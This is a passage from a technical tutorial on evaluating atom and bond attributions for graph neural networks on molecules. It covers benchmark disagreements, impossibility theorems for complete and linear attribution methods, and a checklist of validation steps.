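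### Why the rankings disagree

CAM did best in the 2020 benchmark, input × gradient and IG did best in the 2021 benchmark, and in B-XAIC the best method depends on the column of the results table. Part of the reason is that benchmarks define the correct atoms differently. For example, a molecule of 20 atoms might have two nitro groups of three atoms each, either of which is enough for the model's prediction. IG gives all six nitro atoms the same score and the other 14 atoms 0. A search for the smallest sufficient explanation gives 1 to the three atoms of one group and 0 to the other 17.

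| Correct atoms | AUROC of IG | AUROC of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Whichever group matches better | 0.91 | 1.00 |

B-XAIC and WOMBAT count every occurrence of a pattern, while Rao and colleagues use only the best match. Switching between these rules changes which of two explanations scores higher, even though the model and both explanations stay the same.

The choice of measure matters as much. *BAGEL* (2022) found that GNNExplainer beat gradient methods at node classification when they were scored on how well a prediction survives changes to the unselected inputs. GNNExplainer did worst on two other measures, which resemble $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $\mathrm{Fid}_-$. *BAGEL* points out that GNNExplainer learns its node and feature scores together, but this test used only the node scores.

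*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that a gradient-based method agreed best with the planted motif in graph classification, but methods that generate explanations with a trained network scored highest on fidelity. Scoring nodes worked better than scoring edges for node classification, but worse for graph classification. According to He and Mishne, the study also found popular architectures such as GIN much harder to explain than the simpler GCN.

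Benchmarks also differ in the size of the subgraph a method has to find. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested eight explanation methods on generated graphs with small and large motifs, and found them fairly faithful for triangles but highly unfaithful for large motifs. He and Mishne also cite a finding that existing methods struggle to beat randomly chosen edges on some datasets.

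Some comparisons of attribution methods partly reflect how accurate the models are. Across the architectures in B-XAIC, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of its node explanations was 0.93 for counting rings, but close to 0 for finding boron. For a hard task, explanation quality averaged over good and bad models is therefore a poor measure of the attribution method.

Benchmarks are most relevant when their architecture, prediction type and motif size are similar to the user's own, and small differences in overall rank matter little. The only finding that recurs across these studies is that other methods rarely outperform simple gradient methods at locating a pattern that is present.

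### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell

Better benchmarks would not remove one limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output. They prove that some attributions are no better than guessing for such questions. A one-feature example shows how this can happen:

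$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) \qquad\qquad B(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Functions $A$ and $B$ both equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 0.5 at $x = 1$. With one feature, completeness alone determines the IG score, so it is 0.5 for both. But near $x = 1$, raising the feature raises $A$ and lowers $B$, a difference that appears in their gradients, 1 and −1, but not in their IG scores.

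The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. IG and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meet both requirements.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range that the question is about.
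3. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the user has to decide between two behaviours from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

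$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1, with 0.5 for each. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input, then changes them elsewhere so that their attributions match.

This worst-case result means that an attribution alone gives no guarantee, though some attributions for a particular trained network may still be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. For suitable baselines, any complete and linear attribution gave the wrong sign for the slope in between a quarter and a half of the models.

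They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments did not include graph data.

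The theorem also doesn't transfer directly to molecules. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but an edge or a position in a one-hot code has only two. But the practical problem remains. In earlier examples, a feature that never affects a real prediction got a score of 0.19, and one that does got a score of 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues' answer is to define the question precisely and test it by running the model. Suppose no model's output can change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether any change of up to $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ runs at random values, their test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

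$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

This approach is easier with graphs because an edge is either present or absent. For a molecule with 21 bonds, 21 extra runs of the model give the exact effect of removing each bond, and 210 more cover every pair. Testing every combination would take about two million runs. A 200-step IG calculation needs 200 forward and backward passes, so for a small molecule, testing bonds directly can take less computation than the attribution.

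### A sequence of checks

1. Write the question as a change to the graph, such as replacing this nitrogen with carbon. If you can, run the model on the changed graph and use that result. Attributions are then most useful for choosing which changes to try.
2. Train the same architecture on your own molecules with labels from a simple rule that resembles the mechanism you suspect. Confirm by substitution that the model uses the rule's atoms. If the attributions still miss them, don't rely on those attributions for the real task.
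3. Compare the atom ranking with rankings from several random copies of the model. Where they agree, the ranking says little about what the model learned.
4. Remove the top-ranked atoms or bonds, and then the same number chosen at random from the same molecule. The prediction should change more in the first case. Use the kind of removal that the scores describe, since masking a message and deleting an edge can give different results.
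5. Repeat the removal with chemically valid replacements, and with only part of the selection. If the effect appears only when the remaining graph is unlike any molecule in the training data, treat it as unconfirmed.
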